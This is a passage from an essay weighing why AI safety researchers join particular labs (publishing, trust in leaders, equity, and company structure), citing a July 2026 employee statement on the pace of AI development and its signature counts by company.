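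Safety researchers may care more about publishing than most researchers do. By Shah's rough count, DeepMind and Anthropic published similar numbers of AGI safety papers in 2023 and 2024, while OpenAI published fewer, though the departures of 2024 would have reduced OpenAI's output. Kokotajlo's complaint about publishing at OpenAI also fits this explanation better than it fits a preference for nonprofit control.

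Researchers may be drawn by trust in particular leaders, which is hard to distinguish from the appeal of the structure because leaders usually choose the structure. The clearest evidence comes from cases where the two conflict. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the nonprofit board. SSI's founders asked recruits to trust them without announcing any legal safeguard, and Shah reassured candidates by describing the history of DeepMind's founders. Leaders therefore seem to influence researchers more than structure does, though the staff who backed Altman also had money at stake.

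A researcher who wants shares that could multiply in value should prefer a young company to Google, which was already one of the world's largest companies when most of DeepMind's staff joined. The flow of engineers from DeepMind to Anthropic fits this explanation, but it would also fit a preference for mission-bound structures. DeepMind's high retention suggests that fast-growing equity isn't the only reason people stay at a company.

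### Signatures from Google and Meta

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement on the pace of AI development. A copy from July 28 lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with mission-bound structures, supplied about three-quarters of the signatures, although Google and Meta are much larger.

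If signing reasonably indicates concern about safety, safety-minded staff are concentrated at Anthropic and OpenAI, as one would expect if mission-bound structures attracted them. But most employees of Google and Meta do not work on frontier AI, so total headcount exaggerates the difference. Signing was also easier at some companies than others. Dario Amodei signed, so Anthropic employees who followed his example risked little. Google and Meta have no such structure, yet 253 signatories had joined or stayed at those companies. They include Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist.
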